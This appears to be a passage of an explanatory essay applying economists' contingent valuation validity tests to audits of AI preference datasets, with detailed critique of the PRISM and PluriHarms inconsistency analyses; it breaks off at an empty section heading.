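# Using Contingent Valuation Validity Tests to Audit AI Preference Datasets

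## Valuation surveys, preference datasets and the missing true value

Contingent valuation is a survey method that economists use to estimate what people would pay for a good with no market price, such as a cleaner river or protection for seabirds, or how they would vote on providing it at a stated cost. The first known application dates from 1963. By 2011 there were at least 7,500 studies using this and related survey methods, according to *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016). One economist complained in 1965 that if you "ask a hypothetical question" you "will get a hypothetical response". Over the following decades economists developed tests of whether the responses reflect real preferences. One test is whether fewer people vote for a programme when it costs more.

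AI developers have a similar problem. They train chatbots partly on human judgments about which of two answers is better, but they have no independent record of what the people judging really prefer. A collection of these prompts, answers and judgments is called a preference dataset. The person, or sometimes AI model, that judges the answers is a rater, and the recorded judgment is a label. The economists' tests can be used to audit preference datasets, though some apply much better than others.

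### The vote at a stated cost

*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports a full-scale contingent valuation survey, conducted for the State of Alaska after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in 1989. The spill also set off a long dispute over contingent valuation itself. Interviewers visited a random sample of American households and spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the situation with maps and photographs, including where the oil had spread, how many birds had died and how soon scientists expected the populations to recover. They then described a ten-year programme in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound to prevent a second spill of that kind. Households would help pay for it through a one-time federal tax. After mentioning some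 respectable reasons for voting against the programme, such as having more important uses for the money, the interviewer asked whether the respondent would vote for it if it cost the household, say, $60.

A yes answer means the programme is worth at least $60 to the household, and a no means it is worth less. To learn more, the researchers randomly assigned each household one of four costs. Support fell from 67 per cent at $10 to 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120.

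The quantity behind these votes is willingness to pay, or WTP, the most a person could pay for a change and be no worse off than without it. It has an exact definition, which Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, write in essentially this form:

v(P, Q₀, y) = v(P, Q₁, y − WTP)

Here v is the highest level of well-being the person can reach given prices P, environmental quality Q and income y. In the Alaskan case, Q₀ is the Sound without escort ships and Q₁ is the Sound with them. WTP is the reduction in income that exactly cancels the gain from moving from Q₀ to Q₁. A household with a WTP of $45 is equally well off whether it pays $45 and has the ships or keeps the money and goes without them, so it should vote yes if the cost is $30 and no if it is $60.

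Carson and colleagues chose a single yes-or-no vote to encourage truthful answers, because a government can compel payment of a tax. A respondent who expects to be taxed for the programme can do no better than vote yes if it is worth its cost to them and no if it isn't. Johnston and colleagues also stress consequentiality, which requires respondents to see some chance that the survey will influence the decision and to expect to pay if the programme goes ahead.

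### From choices to scores

In the simplest labelling task, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the usual name for training on such labels) shows how much the details vary. Raters of early Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, used an eight-point scale that forced them to favour one answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, could declare a tie. Other products collect a thumbs up or down on one answer at a time. Despite these differences, nearly every developer trains on comparisons and reduces each one to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer.

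A reward model is trained on these labels to give each answer a single score. The training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model (1952), in which the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's.

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and the formula gives A a 77 per cent chance of winning. If the label shows that the rater chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. If the rater chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.23, or about 1.46, and training adjusts the scores much more, moving them closer together. Over many thousands of pairs, training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

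Economists would find most of this familiar, since they fit similar curves to votes at different costs. But the formula here uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same 77 per cent. A reward score therefore has no natural zero and no unit, whereas WTP is measured in dollars and a WTP of zero means the respondent would pay nothing.

Developers use the scores in two main ways, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains for economists. They can train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its original behaviour, or they can leave the chatbot unchanged, generate several answers and send the user the one with the highest score. Errors in the labels can affect the answers users receive in both cases.

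### PRISM and PluriHarms

Several of the economists' tests cannot be run on many preference datasets because those datasets record little about the people who supplied the labels. Two public datasets do record a good deal about their labelers.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used an online platform for paid research participants to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Before talking to any model, each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from an AI system. In one item, participants moved a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree" to show how far they agreed that it is important for a model to produce factual and informative responses.

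The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them personally and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The opening scores had a small real consequence, because the highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn for the participant to score. PRISM contains 68,371 scored answers from 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

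Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, but they instructed the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not confound the scores. They preferred scores to choices because anyone can turn scores into a ranking later, while a ranking doesn't show how far apart the answers were. They acknowledge that scoring is harder than choosing and adds noise, and that scores are less comparable between people, since one participant's 70 may be another's 85.

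*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has a tighter design, in which 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings. The scale had an example at each end, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a question about how to traffic children at 100, and raters used their own values to judge what fell between. An AI model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, at levels running from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and an algorithm picked 150 of the resulting 62,612. The researchers set the algorithm to take nearly two thirds of the 150 from the three middle levels, where they expected people to disagree. The raters also reported their income, education and politics, and completed questionnaires on values, moral judgment and empathy.

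PluriHarms contains prompts but no answers, so it isn't strictly a preference dataset, and a developer could not use it to teach a reward model which of two answers is better. It is still unusually convenient for an audit because every rater saw every item and each item has an intended place on the scale.

### Judging accuracy without the true value

WTP is the payment at which a person is exactly indifferent, and indifference, as Bishop and Boyle point out, is a state of mind that nobody can observe. Researchers have to infer WTP from votes, and the estimate can depend heavily on how they do it. In the Alaskan survey, a follow-up question at a second cost narrowed down each household's WTP. From the same responses, Carson and colleagues estimated a mean of at least $53.60 with no assumption about how WTP is distributed across households, $97 with one standard assumption, and $79 once they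 allowed for a group of households with no WTP at all. They could compare how well the curves fitted the votes, but had no true mean to check the estimates against.

Preference datasets also lack an observable true value. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the usual working assumption as an "oracular" reward function, which assigns a number to every possible answer in every context and governs the feedback people give. This function corresponds to true WTP and is equally unobservable, but it is less well defined. An equation defines WTP without reference to surveys, and economic theory can then predict how it should vary with, say, income. Little is known about the oracular function except that it is supposed to underlie the labels, so an auditor has to find testable predictions elsewhere.

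There may be no such function. A single score can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences obey certain axioms, and Lambert thinks raters' preferences obey essentially none of them: they drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular on complicated matters, with a rater preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. On that view, some labels have no true value against which to judge their accuracy.

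Bishop and Boyle's proposal for WTP is to separate two kinds of error and then to look for indirect evidence about each. They write the true value as the survey's estimate plus an error, and split the error in two:

true WTP = estimated WTP + sampling error + measurement error

Sampling error comes from interviewing only some of the households in a population. With a proper random sample, it averages out to zero over many repetitions. Measurement error comes from the survey's method and procedures, such as the wording of the question or the form of payment. It may not average out to zero, in which case the estimate is biased.

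They use reliability to refer to the variance of the estimates and validity to refer to bias. They compare a study to an archer. A reliable archer's arrows land close together, while a valid archer's arrows centre on the bull's-eye but may be widely scattered, so an archer can easily be one without being the other.

The same distinction applies to labels, and it explains why collecting more of them is only a partial remedy. If raters who read carefully would choose the shorter of two answers 50 per cent of the time, but the screen layout lowers this to 45 per cent, the estimate has a five-point bias. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 1.6 percentage points to about 0.5, but it leaves the bias unchanged. By contrast, if vague instructions leave raters guessing at what the question means, the labels scatter, and the average may or may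 not move.

The obvious way to check a survey's reliability is to run it again. Similar values in both rounds are evidence that it is reliable, but people may simply be repeating answers they remember. If researchers wait long enough for people to forget, the world may have changed. Bishop and Boyle cite a Spanish study of an oil spill that produced a significantly higher value in 2006 than in 2009. The researchers attributed the difference to the recession rather than to the survey. A noisy survey can also pass this test too easily, because wide margins of error can make quite different values statistically indistinguishable.

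They judge validity by three sorts of evidence. Content validity is whether every part of the researchers' procedure suited the quantity they wanted to measure. Contingent valuation researchers broadly agree on much of this procedure, such as testing drafts of the questionnaire and asking for a yes-or-no vote, but they haven't settled whether to value a programme per person or per household. Checking the content validity of a preference dataset would start with the instructions to raters, but outsiders soon get stuck because, according to Lambert, those instructions normally never leave the lab.

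Construct validity concerns the results. Researchers start with expectations about how the true value should relate to other variables, then check whether the estimates relate to them in the same way. Tests of theoretical validity check the expected relations with price, income and attitudes. Bishop and Boyle say that few if any contingent valuation studies have failed the most basic of these tests, that support should not rise with cost. Researchers can also test convergent validity by comparing two methods of measuring the same thing, without assuming that either is correct. Agreement is encouraging, although both methods could be wrong in the same direction.

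Criterion validity is agreement with a measure that people already accept as close to the truth. For a valuation survey the usual criterion is actual payment, but in practice it hasn't been decisive. Bishop and Boyle report an analysis of 28 studies in which survey values were typically higher than actual payments, with a median ratio of 1.35, a mean of 2.60 and one ratio above 25. Yet contingent valuation gives somewhat lower values than estimates from people's behaviour, such as what they spend on travelling to a lake, with an average ratio of 0.89 in one large review. Whether the surveys seem to overstate or understate value therefore depends on the measure used for comparison. Bishop and Boyle add that in many of the cash experiments, researchers stressed to the survey group that their responses would have no consequences, which took away the reason to answer carefully.

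Only some preference labels can be checked against a criterion. A program can check whether an answer obeyed an instruction to use no capital letters, and a correct solution to a mathematical problem is better than an incorrect one. But developers use preferences mainly where no right answer exists. Bishop and Boyle note the same irony in valuation research, where nobody would use the doubtful method if the trusted one were cheap and widely applicable.

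Bishop and Boyle conclude that reliability and validity are matters of degree and should be judged on the weight of all the evidence. A single failed test may be a fluke or reflect something odd about one study, while frequent failures point to a fault in the procedures. Even a biased estimate can be useful if the direction of the bias is known. For example, if an estimate of benefits is probably too low and still exceeds the costs, the decision is clear enough. This approach seems right for labels too, but it rarely ends an argument, because someone who likes a dataset can explain away any one failure. Bishop and Boyle admit that many disputes about validity arise because people apply different standards.

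### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Machine-learning researchers routinely set aside some of the labels, train the reward model on the rest, and then check how often, on the labels they set aside, the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. Bishop and Boyle mention this kind of test in a footnote as one form of construct-validity testing.

Accuracy on held-out labels is only limited evidence that a reward model is right, because those labels come from the same raters using the same instructions and the same screen. Any systematic error is in both halves of the data. Suppose raters pick the longer answer in 70 per cent of pairs, whatever the answers say. A reward model that only counted words would score 70 per cent on the held-out labels, and it would score higher if raters favoured longer answers more consistently. Now suppose the labels are unbiased but the calls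 are close, with a true gap of only 0.4 between the two answers. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the better answer a 60 per cent chance of winning, so a reward model with perfectly correct scores would agree with only about 60 per cent of these labels, a lower score than the word counter gets on the biased ones.

High accuracy shows that raters were not choosing at random, since no model could reliably predict random choices more than 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", also has some practical value. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that it correlates with the quality of the system trained against the reward model, although the link can weaken when the test prompts differ from those in later use.

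*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reward models as targets for optimisation, not as accurate representations of human values. A developer who takes this view and only wants a good chatbot still has reason to care whether the scores measured anything, because the developer has to find out whether the chatbot is good. Where no right answer exists, that generally means asking people to compare answers again, which raises the same question about what their choices measure.

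Several papers from 2026 propose ways to address that question directly. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) treats collecting labels as a measurement problem, and *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies the economics of valuation surveys, including Bishop and Boyle's work, to evaluating language models. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for applying the idea to RLHF. They identify three assumptions in ordinary practice: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels of raters who disagree recovers the truth. Many researchers have questioned the third assumption and suggested better ways to combine labels. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the other two should be examined first, because there is no point in choosing how to combine preferences before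 knowing whether the labels contain any.

They look mainly for inconsistency, such as one rater giving different scores to the same thing on different occasions. They acknowledge that this approach misses another kind of error. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading consistently to every answer. Asking them the same question twice would not reveal the difference, but asking what they think "helpful" means might.

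## Items whose order or equality is known in advance

To run the simplest validity tests, an auditor only needs to know that one item can't be worth more than another, or that two items are worth the same, not the true value of either. For example, paying $60 for a set of escort ships is worse than paying $30 for them, whatever the ships are worth. Similarly, a correct solution is better than the same solution with a wrong number in the last line.

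### Costs and dominated options

In a contingent valuation survey, support should not rise as the cost rises. The Alaskan votes followed this rule, and Bishop and Boyle say that few if any studies break it. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, found many more exceptions by comparing support at each pair of neighbouring costs. They rebuilt 120 datasets from 51 published studies in which each respondent gave one yes-or-no response at one cost. Support was higher at the higher cost in 22 per cent of the comparisons.

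Both claims can be true, because support can fall over the whole range of costs and still rise at a few steps. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that the reversals may simply be sampling error, since few people see each cost. They did not test this directly, but rough arithmetic supports it. Their datasets averaged about 71 respondents per cost. If around 40 per cent of each group votes yes, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about eight percentage points. If support really falls by six points at each step, chance alone would reverse about 23 per cent of the comparisons between neighbouring costs. Six points a step is realistic, because over the six steps of a survey with seven costs it adds up to 36 points, close to the 33-point fall between the lowest and highest costs in Alaska.

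Researchers often smooth out these reversals before they estimate WTP. If 40 of 100 people vote yes at $20 and 45 of another 100 vote yes at $30, one common method merges the two groups and uses 42.5 per cent for both. The merged figures can never rise with cost, so an auditor has to check the raw votes for reversals. Even reversals that are only noise do some harm. Whitehead and colleagues found that most methods of calculating WTP gave less precise estimates for datasets with more reversals.

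Each respondent in these surveys sees only one cost, so no single respondent can break the rule. Researchers can detect individual errors in discrete choice experiments, a related method in which each person makes several choices between options that differ in a few features, usually including cost. They can add a choice in which one option, called a dominated option, is worse on at least one feature and better on none. Nobody who reads the question and has the preferences the researcher assumes should pick it.

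*A systematic review of the reliability and validity of discrete choice experiments* (Rakotonarivo, Schaafsma and Hockley, 2016) covered 107 articles on environmental goods. Thirty tested whether responses agreed with economic theory, but only three reported how many people preferred a worse level of a feature when everything else was equal: 25 per cent, 21 per cent and 1 per cent. In six studies, between 6 and 28 per cent of people reversed a choice when they met it again. The one study that looked for circular preferences found them in 17 per cent of respondents.

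Three studies are far too few to establish a normal failure rate, but the review suggests that one reason people pick dominated options is that many skip part of the description. Across a dozen results, the share of respondents who said they had not weighed all the features ranged from 15 to 100 per cent. Someone who ignores the cost column will see no difference between two options that differ only in cost.

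Failure rates also understate how many people are guessing, because a guesser passes a single two-option item half the time. If 25 per cent of people fail such an item, all by guessing, about half the sample was guessing.

### Damaged copies and repeated items

For preference labels, a damaged copy is the equivalent of a dominated option. The auditor takes an ordinary answer, introduces one change that can only make it worse, and asks the rater to choose between the original and the copy. The change might be a wrong date, a missing step in a recipe, or a last sentence that contradicts the first. Cutting the answer in half would work poorly, since some raters sensibly prefer short answers. The auditor should scatter these pairs among ordinary ones and put the damaged copy on the left in half of them, to catch anyone who always clicks on the same side. With ten such pairs, a rater who guesses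 has less than one chance in a thousand of getting them all right. A series of increasingly damaged copies would make a scope test, which is more demanding.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose similar "clear case" items, which are answers so obviously wrong, off-topic or exceptional that any attentive rater should agree about them. They would have raters score these items twice to learn how much an attentive person's scores normally vary, and treat only much larger differences as inconsistent. PRISM contains a few such items by accident, because a model sometimes repeated the user's words. One of these useless answers received scores of 47 and 1 from a single rater, and another received 91 and 50 from a single rater.

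Tests of equality use items that deserve the same label. The auditor can show a rater the same item twice, reword it without changing its meaning, or swap the positions of two answers. Exact repeats work better for people than for AI raters, because a model set to give its most probable output will usually repeat its label even if the label is meaningless. Rewording the item or swapping the answers is a harder test for such a model.

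*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, includes a small repeat test. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 cases, or 68 per cent. They did so in 74 per cent of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

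The Bradley–Terry model predicts some disagreement between sessions because it treats every choice as partly random, though this rate of agreement looks poor given that tossing a coin would produce 50 per cent. If participants chose their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, they would agree with themselves on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of repeats, leaving aside ties. They would also reach 68 per cent if they had firm preferences on 36 per cent of the pairs and guessed on the rest. Two judgments of each pair aren't enough to distinguish these cases, even though every label carries some information in the first and nearly two thirds carry none in the second.

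Ghafouri and colleagues lean towards the stricter reading. In their formal model, a person prefers one answer, prefers the other, or has no preference, and someone with a real preference gives the same response almost every time. But they also accept that choosing A over B in 75 per cent of contexts can reveal a weak preference worth training on. Someone who chose this way would give the same answer on only 62.5 per cent of repeats. Developers will therefore find it hard to judge how much inconsistency should worry them until they decide how firm a preference has to be.

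### Similar pairs in PRISM

In most preference datasets, no rater sees the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched PRISM and PluriHarms for nearly identical prompts with scores from the same person. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar content. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and is near 0 for unrelated texts. They kept pairs above 0.9 in PRISM and above 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no rater saw the same prompt twice.

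The researchers called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which is about one standard deviation of such differences in both datasets. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent. They report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms, and conclude that inconsistency is normal and not the fault of a few bad raters.

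The PRISM numbers are much weaker evidence than they look, because the search compared prompts, while PRISM participants scored answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, a participant gave different scores to two different answers to the same question, as PRISM had asked them to do.

The median of 56 per cent probably has the same flaw on a larger scale. It is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20 per cent, but it fits a second count in the paper's appendix, of 43,933 similar pairs from PRISM with an inconsistency rate of 55 per cent. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opened with up to four answers to one prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so the opening turns alone could supply about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt and different answers. Such pairs may well make up most of the 43,933.

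The rate in this count also stays between 54 and 55 per cent as the similarity threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. Ghafouri and colleagues offer this as a sign that the result is robust, but if the search picked out items that deserve the same score, people should be more consistent on identical items than on loosely related ones. One would expect a flat rate if the scores depended on the answers and the search ignored them.

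### The 44 identical items

A better test uses the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, with a mean of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and sorted the cases into four groups, considering the kind of content, whether the answer was clearly good or bad, how extreme the scores were, whether different standards could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it.

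| Classification | Pairs | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The rater has no preference but gives a score anyway | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | The rater is careless or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeats the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
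| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | The rater cares about the issue but has not settled on a view | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered almost at random when researchers repeated a political question months later. A constructed preference can also change between occasions, but each answer reflects something the person cares about. For example, someone might score the neutral reply about Kanye West high when it seems fair and low when it seems evasive.

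The 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues started from inconsistent pairs and left out the repeats that raters scored alike. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 that involved taste, values or a specific task. Generic content was one of the signs they used to identify a non-attitude, so a strong association was almost guaranteed, though they take it as evidence that the categories capture something real. They acknowledge that the sorting was interpretive and that they couldn't observe what any rater was thinking.

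These may not be repeats over time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model at once. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a user who said thanks for some advice about investing, with scores of 100 and 50. This person is unlikely to have had an identical exchange twice. The model probably produced the same text twice in one turn, and the participant scored both copies together. Giving them different scores would still be strange, but it would be better evidence of how people use a pair of sliders than of whether their opinions last. Even the three scores for "Hello" might differ only because the greeting appeared beside better answers on one occasion than on another.

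### Paraphrases and ordered prompts in PluriHarms

PluriHarms gives a cleaner comparison in one respect, because people rated the prompts themselves. But only seven pairs of prompts passed the similarity threshold, each with usable ratings from 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues read the pairs and judged the two prompts equally harmful in only three of them. The other four pairs had a natural order. In one, both prompts were about gaining children's trust online, but the first concerned under-12s and the second 14- to 16-year-olds, so the researchers expected raters to find the first more harmful.

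The researchers judged that most of the pairs with similar embeddings differed in a way that mattered. Embeddings are good at detecting a shared topic, but a small change in wording can make a request much worse without changing its topic.

The headline count of 240 inconsistent pairs includes every gap of 15 points or more, even where the researchers expected a gap. In 106 of the 240, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, and the paper's later analysis counts these ratings as consistent. Without them, the total falls to 134 of 673, or 20 per cent.

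On the three pairs that were supposed to be equal, 70.8 per cent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12.5 per cent were 16 to 30 points apart, and 16.7 per cent were more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues call the last group strongly inconsistent and attribute it to constructed preferences. In the most extreme case, one rater scored two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

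Whether these pairs really deserved equal scores is debatable:

- The reactor prompts are close in meaning, but one asks how to raise the reaction rate rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters gave the first an average of 80 and the second 65. A consistent lean of that size could mean that the wording swayed people or that they noticed a real difference.
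- Two prompts ask how to take an app apart to find its security flaws. One of them adds that the aim is to avoid exploiting the flaws. In a different pair, about self-injury, the researchers treated a stated protective purpose as a reason for a lower score, but here they did not. The averages were almost the same, 48 and 49, yet 22 per cent of raters put the prompts more than 30 points apart.
- The third pair asks about the degrees of senior executives at the bank Goldman Sachs and about where its chief executive studied. These are different questions that happen to be equally harmless. Only 5 per cent of raters put them more than 30 points apart.

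The way Li and colleagues built the dataset gives another reason for doubt. They kept up to two of the AI model's variants of each seed prompt, so two very similar prompts in the final 150 may come from one seed and be meant to differ in harm. An auditor could check this by comparing the intended harm levels of the prompts in each pair.

The high rate of large gaps on the reactor and security prompts still looks like a real problem, because the wording differs only slightly and some of the gaps are enormous. Valuation surveys are similarly fragile. Rakotonarivo and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 39 of 87 reliability results, most of which concerned modest changes to a survey's design or information. Ghafouri and colleagues also tried two pairs of equivalent prompts on 15 new participants. About 13 per cent moved by 15 points or more, though that is only two people.

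On the four ordered pairs, 7.9 per cent of ratings were wrong by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a mild description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic one. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, but concede that this rater may have misread the scale.

The paper describes the scoring of these pairs in two incompatible ways. The main text classes a gap of 16 to 30 points in the expected direction as marginally inconsistent, which would penalise raters for noticing the difference, and gives no category for a gap of more than 30. The appendix classes any gap above 15 points in the expected direction as consistent, and uses "marginal" for two scores within 15 points of each other. The published percentages fit the appendix, so the 65.1 per cent of ratings labelled marginally inconsistent came from people who scored the two prompts about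 the same.

The two prompts about gaining children's trust averaged 86 and 80, and many raters may have considered both close to the worst thing imaginable. Someone who rates both 100 has not put them in the wrong order. Large gaps between the two ratings are more telling. If raters had ignored the content, large gaps would have been about equally common in each direction, but 106 went the expected way and 31 went the other way. As a group, the PluriHarms raters could tell which prompt was worse, though some individuals got it badly wrong.

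### Whether strict raters are more consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and the average harm rating that person gave. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the other half. If this pattern holds, careless labels would make the average rating too lenient rather than cancel out, which would matter more to a developer than any of the percentages above. The pattern also explains why removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict on some prompts.

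"Inconsistency" means something different here, however, and has nothing to do with the seven similar pairs. Three AI models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each rater who had scored at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated a ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size from that rater's scores

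A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, so their scores followed the content to some extent. There was no separate cluster of bad raters, and traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of the variation.

But prompts on the same theme need not be equally harmful, and PluriHarms includes mild, borderline and severe requests by design. A careful rater who distinguishes between asking how to recognise self-harm and asking how to commit it will have a higher variance within that theme than a rater who gives 95 to anything that mentions the subject. The second rater therefore gets a better consistency score on the ratio.

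The ends of the scale create another problem, because a rater whose average is close to 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's overall variance removes part of this effect, since a strict rater's scores are squeezed together on all prompts, but it may not remove all of it. As an example, three imaginary raters agree completely about the order of ten prompts. Five of the prompts share one harmful theme, and the other five are milder and have no theme. The strict rater scores each prompt 40 points higher than the moderate rater does, and the lenient rater scores it 40 points lower, except that no score can go above 100 or below 0.

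| Rater | Five prompts in the theme | Five milder prompts | Mean | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Moderate | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Strict | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 80 | 0 |

All three raters started from the same judgments, but the strict rater appears perfectly consistent and the lenient one the least consistent. The limits of the scale alone can therefore produce a negative correlation.

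The example depends on the milder prompts having no theme. If they formed a second theme, the strict and lenient raters would have the same average ratio. The real themes are all categories of harm, so mild prompts are probably more likely to fall outside them, but that is a guess. An auditor could check with a simulation that gives every rater the same underlying order of prompts, shifts the scores to match each rater's actual average, cuts them off at 0 and 100, and measures how much of the −0.65 correlation reappears. Until someone does this, the correlation is weak evidence that careless raters are more lenient.

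### What a rater proves by passing

These tests are cheap enough to build into new datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't just remember their first response. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to identify someone who clicks at random but not to rank the other raters, because with 20 repeats and a true agreement rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is about nine percentage points.

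Passing these items shows that a rater paid attention and read the item the same way each time, which matters because no later analysis can recover a preference from random clicks. It does not show that the rater understood "helpful" as the developer intended. For example, a rater who always chooses the longer answer will pass every repeat and every item whose damaged copy has lost a sentence. That rater fails only if the auditor also damaged some answers by adding a false sentence, which makes the worse answer longer.

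An auditor can design damaged copies to catch habits like this one, but only habits that somebody already suspects. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for learning how raters understand a word such as "helpful". One is to interview 10 to 20 raters about how they reached their judgments. Another is to look for items that get different labels from groups of raters who otherwise score alike, since those groups may understand the item differently.

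## Scope tests in valuation surveys

Scope tests check whether the good being valued affects people's responses. A respondent can vote sensibly on costs of $30 and $60 without paying much attention to what the money would buy. Researchers describe a smaller and a larger version of the good, estimate WTP for each, and test whether it is higher for the larger one. The larger version usually contains everything in the smaller one. Someone who would pay $30 to protect a beach should pay at least $30 to protect the same beach and the marsh behind it, and more than $30 if the marsh is worth anything to them.

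*Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) uses a 2013 survey of 1,400 Norwegians about oil spills in the Lofoten Archipelago, in Arctic Norway. Each respondent read about one of four spills, labelled small, medium, large and very large. A table listed the birds and seals the spill would kill, the length of shoreline it would soil and the time before local seafood was safe again. The respondent then voted on paying between 100 and 2,500 Norwegian kroner (NOK) more in tax each year to prevent that spill. Estimated willingness to pay rose with the size of the spill, from NOK 1,086 for the small one to 1,418 for the medium, 1,639 for the large and 1,869 for the very large.

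Whether this counts as a pass depends on which spills are compared. If size made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the smallest and largest spills would appear in only about two surveys in a thousand. But the average p-value across all six pairs of spills is 0.14, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The comparison between the smallest and largest spills is probably the better guide, because averaging p-values is an odd way to combine tests and only 200 people read about each of the two middle spills.

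### Internal and external tests

The Lofoten test was external, meaning separate random samples valued the different versions. In an internal test, the same respondents value more than one version. Surveys routinely pass internal tests, but *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation* (Carson and Czajkowski) says researchers consider them weaker evidence because respondents can easily see how the versions differ. A person who has just offered $30 for one lake knows that offering $30 for five would look inconsistent, and can offer $50 without having thought about what either is worth to them.

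External tests are also statistically harder to pass because they compare different households. Suppose WTP varies between households with a standard deviation of $80, and the larger version is worth exactly $10 more to every household. An internal test would show the $10 difference in each household. An external test with 200 households per version would compare two averages, and the standard error of their difference would be $8, so the test would detect the $10 difference only about a third of the time.

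In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) thinks critics dismiss internal tests too quickly. He describes a Californian survey in which each respondent valued three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake. They valued the second rise more than the first, but put little value on the third, which would have toppled many of the mineral towers that make the lake famous. People who simply offered more money for more water would not have answered this way. Carson and Czajkowski add that shoppers normally compare products side by side, so an internal test may be closer to an ordinary purchase.

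### The bird study and the NOAA panel

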